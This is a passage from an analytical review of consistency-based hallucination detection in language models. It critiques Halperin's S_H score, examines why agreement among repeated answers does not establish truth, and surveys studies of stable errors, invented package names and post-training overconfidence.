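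Halperin's aim of making different prompts comparable is reasonable, but the divisor reflects only the prompt, not how the model answered it. A nonsensical prompt may cover many topics simply because it joins two distant fields, and the division would then lower its score.

Formatting can also affect the divisor. The sentences Halperin prints in his second paper include stray text from the paraphrases of the *Hamlet* prompt. One topic contains only section markers, and another contains only the unfinished instruction "End your output with…", which is not in the original prompt. Halperin considers it a strength that the new clustering isolates such artifacts, but they still add to the prompt's apparent variety and therefore increase the divisor.

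The Wasserstein distance, which does not depend on the clusters, was 0.7276, the second highest in set B. It therefore does not support the idea that the nonsensical answers stayed unusually close to the prompt. Before division, the prompt had a small lead over AI trends, about four-fifths of which came from the topic divergence.

Another problem is that the published topic values appear to be square roots of the divergence in Halperin's definition. When two mixes of topics are similar, their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. For the pooled sentences of the nonsensical prompt, Halperin reports Kullback-Leibler divergences of 0.0237 and 0.0244, which imply a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.006. He instead reports 0.0774, which is about the square root of 0.006. The other prompts in set B follow the same pattern.

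Squaring the published averages gives a rough correction. The nonsensical prompt's total before division becomes 0.224, about the same as the 0.221 for Keynes and Hayek. After division, it is still the lowest, at roughly 0.087 against 0.098. Halperin gives no margin of error for S_H, so it is unclear whether gaps of this size would appear again in a new set of answers.

### What the prompt asked for

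The Baroque prompt asked for a "fictional name" and an 18th-century year, so a model that supplied them was following instructions. The request for a fictional name may also have suggested that the whole exercise was fiction, in which case a made-up link between gluons and figured bass is not clearly a hallucination. The two Hubble prompts, by contrast, asked for correct values.

The request could also have encouraged invention by requiring GPT-4o to put the name and year in JSON, a machine-readable format with labelled fields. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models a social-media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers, but in all 40 when it had to fill in a JSON form. When the form allowed "insufficient evidence", it invented none.

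In a second experiment, on support tickets without a transcript of the customer's call, GPT-5.5 invented a value in all 20 trials for a field with a fixed list of moods. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that no quote was available. The year in the Baroque prompt resembles the mood field, since every permitted value was wrong.

Usman worked alone, used small samples and did not test GPT-4o. The effect also varied between models; Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused to complete the social-media form in all 40 trials. His results therefore do not show that the JSON line caused GPT-4o's response, but they make it a plausible contributor. The prompts in set B also differed in whether they asked for JSON, and the one on Keynes and Hayek did not.

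Reading the answers would settle some of these doubts, but Halperin's original paper includes none of the 40 answers. He refers to an "evasion strategy", by which he clearly means inventing a theory, though the phrase could also describe politely refusing to discuss one. The semantic entropy for the original wording, 0.6253 bits, is also puzzling. Sorting 32 sentences into one group of 27 and another of five would give this value, for example. A 100-word analysis usually makes several distinct points, so either GPT-4o repeated itself a great deal or the software grouped sentences too loosely.

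The forty answers all come from one model and one nonsensical prompt, so the sample size is one for any claim about nonsensical prompts in general. Even if nonsense had no effect on S_H and the order in set B were random, that prompt would have the lowest score one time in four.

### Halperin's replies and the Semantic Box

The Semantic Box's boundary between low and high instability is inconsistent. Halperin's advice to calibrate the scores for each field is a fair answer to this problem, since a user could then set different boundaries for telescope summaries and literary ones.

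But the chart puts the two Hubble summaries in opposite corners. The shorter one is Halperin's example of factual recall. The longer one had lower instability than *Hamlet* (0.2918 against 0.3297) and higher exploration (7.15 against 5.14), so any pair of thresholds that puts *Hamlet* under "faithful interpretation" must also put the longer summary there.

Better thresholds also could not separate a repeated fabrication from a repeated rejection with the same score. In Halperin's idea of self-calibration, the software generates stricter and looser versions of each prompt. But the versions of a nonsensical prompt would probably be nonsensical too, so the user would be comparing one set of fabrications with another.

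His remaining proposal, a second model that classifies the prompt as trivial, complex or nonsensical, supplies information that S_H lacks, but it looks only at the prompt. Even a perfect classifier would mark the honest model's repeated "there was no such influence" as a candidate confident hallucination, because the request was nonsensical and the answers were stable. To avoid this, the second model would also have to read the answer and decide whether the answer accepts the premise. S_H would then be needed only to estimate how often the same thing would happen again, and a direct measure of agreement would do that more simply.

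### A test of the claim

A proper test would need many nonsensical prompts, each paired with a sensible one of the same length, output format and number of topics. It should also include sensible prompts that join distant fields, to separate any effect of nonsense from the effect of breadth. A natural partner for the Baroque prompt would be one about the influence of acoustics on Baroque harmony. It also combines physics and music, but it has true answers, because in the 1720s the composer Jean-Philippe Rameau drew on Joseph Sauveur's research into overtones for his theory of harmony.

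*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows one way to build such a set. It pairs each of 25 known facts with a matching falsehood, presented in five ways, and adds 20 control prompts with true premises. The model under test, Minerva-7B, answered wrongly on 29 of the 125 misleading prompts, including 18 of the 25 that simply presupposed the falsehood but only 3 of the 25 that used another framing. A test with only one kind of wording could therefore seriously overstate or understate how often a model fabricates.

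The format should vary too. Each prompt could appear once as a request for prose, once with a JSON form that allows "no such connection", and once with a JSON form that does not. None should ask for fictional details. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* matches the lengths of true and false answers to within 20%, so a detector cannot succeed merely because one kind is longer. The same precaution would be useful here, since corrections may well be shorter than inventions.

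People who do not know the scores should then label every answer as a fabrication, a rejection or a mixture. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) collected examples of mixtures, in which the answer affirms a false statement and pushes back on it only indirectly. BullshitBench has a middle label for answers that identify a problem but still engage with the premise. Its three judge models give the same label only about 80% of the time, so people should read at least the disputed answers.

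Each prompt needs a label of its own as well, since a model may reject the premise under one wording and accept it under another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates questions that a model gets wrong on every rewording, without ever expressing uncertainty, from those that it gets wrong as first worded but right on at least one variant. (Confusingly, it calls the former "confabulation", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that change from run to run.)

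Halperin's claim would then lead to two predictions. Among nonsensical prompts, repeated fabrications should score lower than rejections. If a low score is to be a useful warning in ordinary use, these fabrications should also score lower than correct answers to the matched sensible prompts. The analysis should compare S_H with measures that need less computation, such as direct agreement between answers and the share of an answer's words that appear in the prompt. If this word overlap did as well as S_H, the score would probably be detecting answers that repeat the prompt's wording.

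For a larger study, Halperin plans to generate long answers to questions from two existing benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HaluEval, have people label the answers, and learn the boundaries of the Semantic Box from the results. That would improve the thresholds, but neither benchmark is built around matched pairs of sensible and nonsensical requests.

The precision of such a test depends partly on which models it includes. At GPT-4o's 12% rate of clear pushback, 100 nonsensical prompts would yield only about 12 rejections to compare with the rest, and even a useless score could have an AUROC anywhere from about 0.33 to 0.67 by chance. With 200 fabrications and 200 rejections, that range would narrow to about 0.44 to 0.56. The test should therefore include both models that seldom reject nonsense and models that often do, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which clearly pushed back on 91% of the questions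 in Arena's results. It should also compare fabrications with rejections from the same model, because otherwise a difference in writing style between two models could be mistaken for a difference between fabrication and rejection.

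## Why does agreement among answers not establish that they are true?

The problem with S_H on the Baroque prompt is an example of a limit on every consistency-based detector. Imagine two worlds that contain the same language model, in which ten runs of one question return the same ten answers. The worlds differ only in the fact the question is about, so the answers are true in one world and false in the other. A detector whose only inputs are the prompt and the answers must calculate the same score in both, so it will be wrong in one world whether it passes the answers or flags them.

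A model can keep giving the same answer after the fact has changed. Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom on 4 July 2024, and Keir Starmer replaced him the next day. A model whose training data ended in 2023 and which had no access to the news might name Sunak as prime minister in all ten runs on both days. The semantic entropy would be zero each day, even though the answer would be false on the second.

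More samples, more paraphrases or a better way of grouping the answers would not help, because none of them adds information about who holds the office. Measurements taken inside the model would not help either, because the model is identical in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, a detector needs an input that differs between them, such as a news report or an answer that a person has checked.

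Agreement can be evidence that an answer is true, even though it is not proof. If a model names Earth as the third planet from the sun ten times out of ten, there is no serious possibility that the answer is false. How much agreement should raise confidence depends on how often that kind of model repeats the same false answer to that kind of question. Researchers can measure this only by comparing the model's answers with known facts.

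### A formal impossibility result

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove a related theorem about a detector with more information. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, but is not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement.

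Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector trained only on true statements can learn to recognize hallucinations only if a learner could work out from such statements which world is real. Earlier results in learning theory, by Gold and Angluin, imply that very few collections of worlds meet this condition.

A small example shows how detection fails. Number all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suppose the model produces every one of them. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on, while in one further world every statement is true. Now let an adversary choose the order of the examples:

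1. The adversary repeats statement 1. This fits world 1, where the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually return that verdict.
2. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector returns the same verdict again, then moves on to statement 3, and continues in this way forever.
3. Every statement has now appeared as a true example, so the model never hallucinates. But the detector has returned the wrong verdict infinitely many times and never settles on the right one.

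(The paper's own example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, appears to be a slip. The smallest number shown so far eventually identifies the world, so detection is possible there.)

The result changes if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. It can then declare a hallucination as soon as it finds that the model would produce one of them. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this method always works eventually, but their proof assumes that the detector will eventually receive every possible statement with a correct label.

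The theorem also assumes that every statement is either true or false, the examples contain no errors, the model receives no prompts, and the detector has unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi and colleagues argue that these simplifications make the task easier, so the negative result should carry over to real systems. But their task is also harder than the practical one in another respect. The detector must judge the whole model, which fails if it can produce a single false statement, and must judge correctly in every possible world. A practical detector ranks individual answers and is useful if it does so much better than chance, and the theorem does not rule out an AUROC of 0.79, or even 0.99, on that task.

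### Why agreement often accompanies truth

Most factual questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent mistakes tend to differ. Suppose that on each run a model has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise picks at random from ten wrong ones. The probability that two runs both give the right answer is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the probability that they give the same wrong answer is 0.6 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.036. Two matching runs are therefore right 82% of the time, even though a single run is usually wrong. Three matching runs are right 97% of the time.

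Now suppose that whenever the model is wrong, it gives the same answer. Two runs match on that answer with probability 0.36, so a matching pair is right only 31% of the time. Each additional matching run makes the answer less likely to be true, so three matching runs are right only 23% of the time.

Agreement among answers is weaker evidence that they are true when their errors share a cause. Ten newspapers that each sent a reporter give much better evidence than ten that reprinted the same agency story. Repeated runs of one model are more like the reprints, because every run uses the same weights, learned from the same training text. Additional runs give a more precise estimate of how often the model produces each answer, but no new information about the subject.

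Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) give an example in *Rethinking Hallucinations*. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger during the American civil rights movement, Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks, although Claudette Colvin had refused nine months earlier. Ganesh et al. suspect that the model picked up the better-known story because it is more common online.

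### How closely frequency tracks accuracy

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested whether answers that a model gives more often are more likely to be right. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that each have a single correct answer. The question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had got wrong. The researchers put each question to a model 100 times at temperature 1 and checked the most frequent answer. In every model they tested, more frequent answers were more often right. The match was closest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, where frequency and accuracy were roughly equal.

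The study grouped answers by matching text rather than meaning, which could understate how often a model gave the same answer. It also estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources disagree or more than one answer is correct. A few of the repeated answers marked wrong in such a test may therefore be defensible.

*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) had already found that how often a model repeated an answer worked relatively well as a measure of confidence on unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The probability the model assigned to its answer also worked relatively well.

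*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tries to explain when a model's confidence should match its accuracy. The researchers tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, used a language model to reduce each answer to a short form, and treated the share that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable after post-training, and also when a base model reasoned step by step before answering.

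Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on how a base model is trained. Training reduces the model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's answers agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the majority answers would reduce the loss, so training should already have made this easy improvement. This argument works only if the model can predict how its answers will be distributed before it starts writing one, which is difficult if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove one of the argument's three steps and give partial support for the other two.

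On this explanation, agreement depends directly on the training text and only indirectly on the facts. If nearly every relevant document repeats a myth, a base model can achieve a low loss by repeating it on every run. Calibration is also an average over many answers. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 100 will be wrong, and all of those could concern the same topic.

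This explanation gives no guarantee for post-trained models, which are the ones most people use. The link can still hold for them, as o1-preview did well on SimpleQA even though it is post-trained and reasons before answering. But a developer has to check each model rather than assume that an answer given 90% of the time is right 90% of the time.

The strength of the link between agreement and correctness can change even when the models and questions stay the same. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, varying the supporting material. Their stability score is 100% if every run chooses the same option, and they warn that it is not a calibrated probability of being correct. The table compares right answers with "high-risk" errors, those that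 could lead to real harm, delay or serious mismanagement if a doctor acted on them.

| Material supplied with the question | Stability of right answers | Stability of high-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 87.8% |
| A clinician's explanation supporting the right answer | 98.5% | 85.4% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 96.8% | 93.0% |

Right answers were more stable in all three cases, but the gap ranged from 13 points with the clinician's explanation to 4 points with the search report. Multiple-choice questions also have only three or four wrong options, so wrong answers can vary less than they would in free text.

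Cherif found only a weak link between consistency and correctness in small models. He sorted 600 answers into eight equal groups by how closely they agreed with the answers from repeated runs. In the least consistent group, 73% of the answers were wrong, compared with 36% in the most consistent. Much of this difference may come from the mix of questions, because the models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions, which target common misconceptions, but only 2.5% of the school science questions.

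### What a stable answer is worth

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and 630 of those right answers are stable. How far a user can trust a stable answer then depends on how many of the 300 wrong answers are also stable.

| | If 20% of errors are stable | If 60% of errors are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and right | 630 | 630 |
| Stable and wrong | 60 | 180 |
| **Share of stable answers that are wrong** | **8.7%** | **22.2%** |
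| Unstable and right | 70 | 70 |
| Unstable and wrong | 240 | 120 |
| Share of unstable answers that are wrong | 77.4% | 63.2% |

Checking for agreement helps in both cases, since stable answers are wrong less often than the 30% rate for all answers. But a user who accepts every stable answer accepts three times as many errors in the second case as in the first. The user sees only the number of stable answers, 690 or 810, and could easily take the larger number as a sign of a better model.

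The share of stable answers that are wrong also depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose the model gets only 400 of the 1,000 right, while 90% of right answers and 20% of errors are stable, as in the first case. That gives 360 stable right answers and 120 stable wrong ones, so 25% of the stable answers are wrong. The AUROC of a rule that treats any disagreement as suspect is 0.85 in both the easy and the hard version, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. A user therefore cannot infer from a good published AUROC how often a stable answer will be wrong.

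### Do detector scores follow consistency or correctness?

Ganesh and colleagues measured consistency and correctness separately in 16 open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. They varied each prompt by reordering the worked examples or the answer options, or by paraphrasing. They counted a question as consistent if two randomly chosen versions of its prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same choice.

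Accuracy and consistency often did not go together. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, at 34.8% and 34.6%, but reordering the options changed the first model's choice at least once on 60.5% of the questions and the second's on 31.0%. The base version of Llama 3 8B was more accurate than the Instruct version on this benchmark, at 40.1%, but less consistent, changing its choice on 48.3% of the questions.

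They then examined four detection scores on three of the benchmarks:

- perplexity;
- the entropy of the probabilities across the answer options;
- the similarity between the model's internal representations of the question with and without the answer;
- the probability of "Yes" when the researchers asked the model whether the answer was correct.

The last loosely adapts SelfCheckGPT. None of the four compares repeated answers, so they are not consistency-based detectors in the sense used here, although they rely on the model's own uncertainty.

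For each model, Ganesh and colleagues calculated the average score of its right answers and of its wrong answers. They compared the 16 pairs of averages with a Wilcoxon test, which checks whether paired values differ systematically, then did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. With three benchmarks and four scores, this gave 12 tests of each kind. At the usual 5% level, the scores differed significantly by consistency in 11 of the 12 tests and by correctness in 6. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly by consistency and none by correctness.

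Ganesh and colleagues conclude that "detection techniques detect consistency, not correctness", which is stronger than their evidence supports. Half of the tests found a difference in scores between correct and incorrect answers. They also acknowledge that a significance test on averages shows little about how well a score ranks individual answers. A p-value alone does not show whether wrong answers had the more suspicious scores. A safer conclusion is that these scores were more reliably related to consistency than to correctness.

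When the consistency threshold was lowered from 80% to 70%, the counts became 12 of 12 for consistency and 4 of 12 for correctness. The pattern is similar, but the change in the correctness count is odd, because whether an answer is right should not depend on the consistency threshold.

The 16 models are also old. The newest are from the 2024 Llama 3 family, and several others are from 2021 and 2022. Many belong to the same families, so they are not independent cases. Ganesh and colleagues did not test newer detectors, nor did they test free-form answers, which are closer to how people normally use these systems.

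### Stable errors under other definitions

In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, published in January 2026, Flouro and Chadwick remove the blind spot by changing what counts as a hallucination. They use the word only for answers that change when someone rewords the question. They call a stable wrong answer "incorrectness" and attribute it to bias or missing knowledge. Stable answers are never hallucinations under this definition, so a consistency measure cannot miss a hallucination by finding the answers stable.

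The paper's own example shows that its definition of hallucination doesn't account for whether answers are true. Flouro and Chadwick compressed Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with about 600 million parameters, by removing 32% of its parameters in stages and retraining it to imitate a larger model. They asked both versions "What is the largest planet?" in ten different wordings. The original gave various answers, including Jupiter, and its most common answer appeared only twice. The compressed model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. Its stability on this question had tripled, so it hallucinated less by the paper's definition, even though its most common answer was wrong.

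Flouro and Chadwick present the example as a warning and advise developers to always report accuracy alongside stability. They also have a commercial interest in stability, because their paper promotes compression as a way to make models more reliable and they work for SparseTech, which develops the compression method and describes it as "patent pending".

Their results for that method are mixed. In the main experiment, stability rose from 23.8% to 55.9%. In a separate test on 50 factual prompts it fell from 44.0% to 23.2%, and on 50 arithmetic prompts it rose only from 29.6% to 31.6%. They attribute the fall on factual prompts to the compressed model collapsing onto stable but wrong answers. But a lower score means the answers became less stable, so the planet question cannot be typical of that test. The experiment used one tiny model, so it illustrates that a model can become more stable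 and less accurate at the same time, but it does not show how often this happens.

Cherif keeps a broad definition of hallucination and treats stability as a sign of truth, describing low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". But in the small models he tested, wrong answers tended to have slightly lower entropy than correct ones, giving an overall AUROC of about 0.47 before he corrected the scores. He suggests that the models converged on common misconceptions when they were wrong and varied their wording more when they were right.

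That plausible explanation does not fit his breakdown by question set. On TruthfulQA, where misconceptions should matter most, the original scores were slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55. They were most clearly reversed on the school science questions, with an AUROC of about 0.30, but only 5 of those 200 answers were wrong. For these models, low entropy was almost no help in telling whether an answer was true.

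## How often do models repeat the same wrong answer, and why?

How much a user can trust agreement between a model's repeated answers depends largely on what share of the model's errors are stable. In Arana and colleagues' test of four commercial models, 40 of the 101 errors were stable over five runs. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter definition of a stable error and measured how the number of these errors changes with model size.

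### Stable errors in small and large models

Tan and colleagues first take the model's answer at temperature 0. If it is wrong, they draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and check whether the answers in each pair entail each other. They call the error "self-consistent", their term for a stable error, only if all 16 answers mean the same thing. A model that gives a particular wrong answer on 95% of its runs would pass this test less than half the time, since 0.95^15 is about 0.46. But answers vary less at temperature 0.5 than at temperature 1, which makes the test easier to pass.

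The study tested nine post-trained models, five from the Qwen2.5 family with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four from the Llama 3 family with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors but about as many stable errors, or slightly more, so stable errors made up a larger share of their total.

Part of this steady number could come from faulty questions, like those Wei and colleagues found in SimpleQA, because a model of any size that gives the true answer to such a question will be marked wrong on every run. Tan and colleagues checked 300 of their automatic grades against human annotation and found one disagreement, but even an accurate grader can mark a true answer wrong if the reference answer is faulty.

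### Detection scores for stable and unstable errors

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They built one test set with only stable errors and another with the same number of unstable errors, and paired both with the same number of right answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Unstable errors | Stable errors |
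|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state, same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| The same classifier, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

The definition of a stable error largely determines the result for semantic entropy. Tan and colleagues selected errors on which repeated samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors is close to zero. Correct answers can only have similar or higher entropy, which the detector treats as a sign of error, so its AUROC is about 0.5 or below.

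The other detectors do not compare samples, so their results are more informative. They all did worse on stable errors too. The classifier was still the best of them, and its scores rose when Tan and colleagues added information from a second model.

### The cost to a detector

A simple formula shows how much stable errors reduce a detector's overall AUROC. Let s be the share of errors that look exactly like right answers to the detector, and let a be its AUROC on all other errors. Now pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random:

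- With probability 1 − s, the wrong answer is one that the detector can recognize, and it ranks that answer as more suspect with probability a.
- With probability s, the wrong answer looks like a right one, and the ranking is no better than a coin toss.

The overall score is therefore

AUROC = (1 − s)a + s/2.

With a = 0.95, the formula gives 0.86 if 20% of errors look like right answers and 0.68 if 60% do. In Arana and colleagues' counts, s is 0.40 and a is 0.95, so the formula predicts 0.77. The actual figure is slightly lower, at 0.76, because some right answers were unstable. This made the stable errors look a little less suspect than the average right answer.

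A detector's AUROC can fall because the model has improved. Suppose a small model makes 240 unstable errors and 60 stable ones, while a larger model makes 40 unstable errors and the same 60 stable ones. The stable share of errors, s, rises from 20% to 60%, and the AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.68, even though the detector misses the same 60 errors in both cases and recognizes the others equally well.

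By the same formula, if a share s of errors look exactly like right answers, a detector's AUROC cannot exceed 1 − s/2, even if it recognizes every other error perfectly. A published AUROC therefore limits how large s can have been. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, so at most 42% of errors can have looked exactly like right answers.

### Harder questions and newer models

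Repeated errors can be very common on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding examined about 265,000 samples, drawn 50 at a time. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, when at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. These errors often recurred when different people ran the test with different prompts.

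The 48% is a rough estimate. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that the samples came from students on a graduate course, who ran the tests separately and did not log the exact model version. Some of the agreement also reflected an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options in a separate check, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

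Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the GPT-4.1 data to study how wrong answers agree. If a model has a 0.7 probability of picking a particular wrong option each time it answers a question, about 70% of fifty independent draws will agree on that option. Zhang and colleagues estimated such preferences for each question from some batches of samples, simulated independent draws, and compared the simulated agreement with the real agreement in other batches where the majority was wrong.

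For GPT-4.1, fixed preferences reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers in GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% in AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Differences between batches could account for the rest. In five open models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 families, all tested under a single procedure, fixed preferences reproduced almost all of the agreement on wrong answers, so extra samples would mostly repeat the same wrong answer.

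*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of consistency, namely whether a model applies a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for benchmark performance.

No published study appears to give a rate of stable factual errors for the leading commercial models of 2026. The resampling experiments above used older commercial models or open ones. Research on software packages that models invent has tested newer commercial models, but with only one answer per prompt.

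### Errors that come from the training data

Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data, as in the Rosa Parks example, could cause stable errors, but they do not test this. One of their results suggests that widely shared misconceptions are not the main cause. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. But Llama 3.1 70B is a much larger model, so the overlap may be low because it answered more of these questions correctly.

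Many errors look like confusion between related things rather than common myths. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, sorted wrong answers that models had rated as nearly certain into four types:

- 44.2% named a close neighbour in the same subject, such as Ian Fleming instead of John le Carré as the author of *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*.
- 31.8% named a better-known or more typical example, such as Saskatoon instead of Regina as the capital of Saskatchewan.
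- 14.6% named a contemporary, such as Yukio Mishima instead of Yasunari Kawabata as the winner of the 1968 Nobel Prize in Literature.
- 9.4% were plausible inventions, such as a made-up founding year for a university.

In the first three types, the wrong answer probably appears near the right one in a lot of text. A model could learn to associate the two without ever reading the false claim. However, the classification does not trace any of the errors to particular documents.

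Invented software packages give better evidence that different models share errors. A package is ready-made code that programmers download by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker who registers one of these names can infect the computer of anyone who installs the package. The attack is practical only if models keep inventing the same names. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 19.7% of recommended packages did not exist and the models invented 205,474 distinct names.

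In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts from that study to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. The models invented 2,282 distinct package names in total, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 made up 5% of the invented names but 42% of the mentions of nonexistent packages.

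Just over half of the 104 names differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned from tutorials that refer to packages by informal names, or may have applied a naming convention too broadly. The prompts may also have steered all five models towards the same name. He took only one answer per prompt from each model, so his results show that names recur across prompts and models, but not how often a model would repeat a name when asked the same question again.

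### Sharper answers after post-training

Post-training can make errors more stable by moving probability from many possible answers to one. Huang and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers people, places and works of varying fame. They counted an error as high-probability if the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for the tokens in its answer was at least 95%. For example, Mistral 7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with a mean token probability of 99.2%.

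The table gives the number of high-probability errors. The last two columns, calculated from the same counts, give the share of high-probability answers that were wrong.

| Model | Errors, base | Errors, post-trained | Increase | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% | 25.6% |
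| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Post-training led the models to rate many more of their answers as nearly certain, and a larger share of those answers were wrong. Even so, high-probability errors made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For Qwen3 8B, high-probability errors rose 35-fold after post-training in the main table but tenfold (from 92 to 924) in a breakdown by question set. For Llama 3.1 8B, they rose 16-fold in the main table but 29-fold (from 23 to 672) in the breakdown, and a third table puts the base model's count at 63. The tables also disagree on whether post-training reduced accuracy, which fell for all five models in the main table but rose for every model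 listed in the breakdown. Both the main table and the breakdown show at least a tenfold rise in high-probability errors, so the evidence for an increase is much stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

Some of the increase came from the chat format, the standard layout that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Huang and colleagues also gave three post-trained models the bare question without this layout:

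| Model | Errors, base | Errors, post-trained, chat format | Errors, post-trained, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for most of the overconfidence. However, removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase in high-probability errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama 3, so the format was the larger factor for two of the three models. The weights clearly matter too, since the post-trained models without that format still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models.

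A comparison of successive training stages links the increase more closely to post-training. In Tülu 3, a series of openly documented models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model made 63 high-probability errors. The number rose to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on people's or models' preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

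Huang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for the preference stage. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, by widening the gap between their probabilities. The training objective rewards widening this gap no matter how wide it already is. Huang and colleagues argue that this pushes a model towards certainty even on subjects where its knowledge is limited.

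To test the idea, they capped the gap and trained Mistral 7B with and without the cap. After eight passes through the preference data, the model made 2,409 high-probability errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the cap. After one pass, it made 1,630 and 1,591. The cap therefore made a large difference only after unusually long training, so the unlimited gap may explain little of the increase in models with a shorter preference stage.

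### Resampling the high-probability errors

Huang and colleagues also tested whether high-probability errors were stable. They took 1,000 of these errors from Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B and drew ten more answers to each question. They report that 68.4% of Mistral's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3's persisted at temperature 0.7.

It is unclear what "persisted" means. If 68.4% of Mistral's errors recurred in all ten samples, those errors had zero entropy. The remaining errors would then need an average entropy of 2.47 nats to produce the reported overall average of 0.782, but the entropy of ten answers cannot exceed 2.30 nats. If the figure means that 68.4% of individual samples repeated the error, then fewer than 68.4% of errors recurred in all ten samples, and the figure would be surprisingly low for short answers that the model rated as nearly certain.

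They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. They do not say which questions these figures cover, and the 0.78 does not appear in any of their tables. The closest results in the tables are for a simpler measure of agreement, which scored 0.535 on Mistral 7B and 0.516 on Qwen3 8B. Those tests compared 500 high-probability errors with 500 high-probability correct answers.

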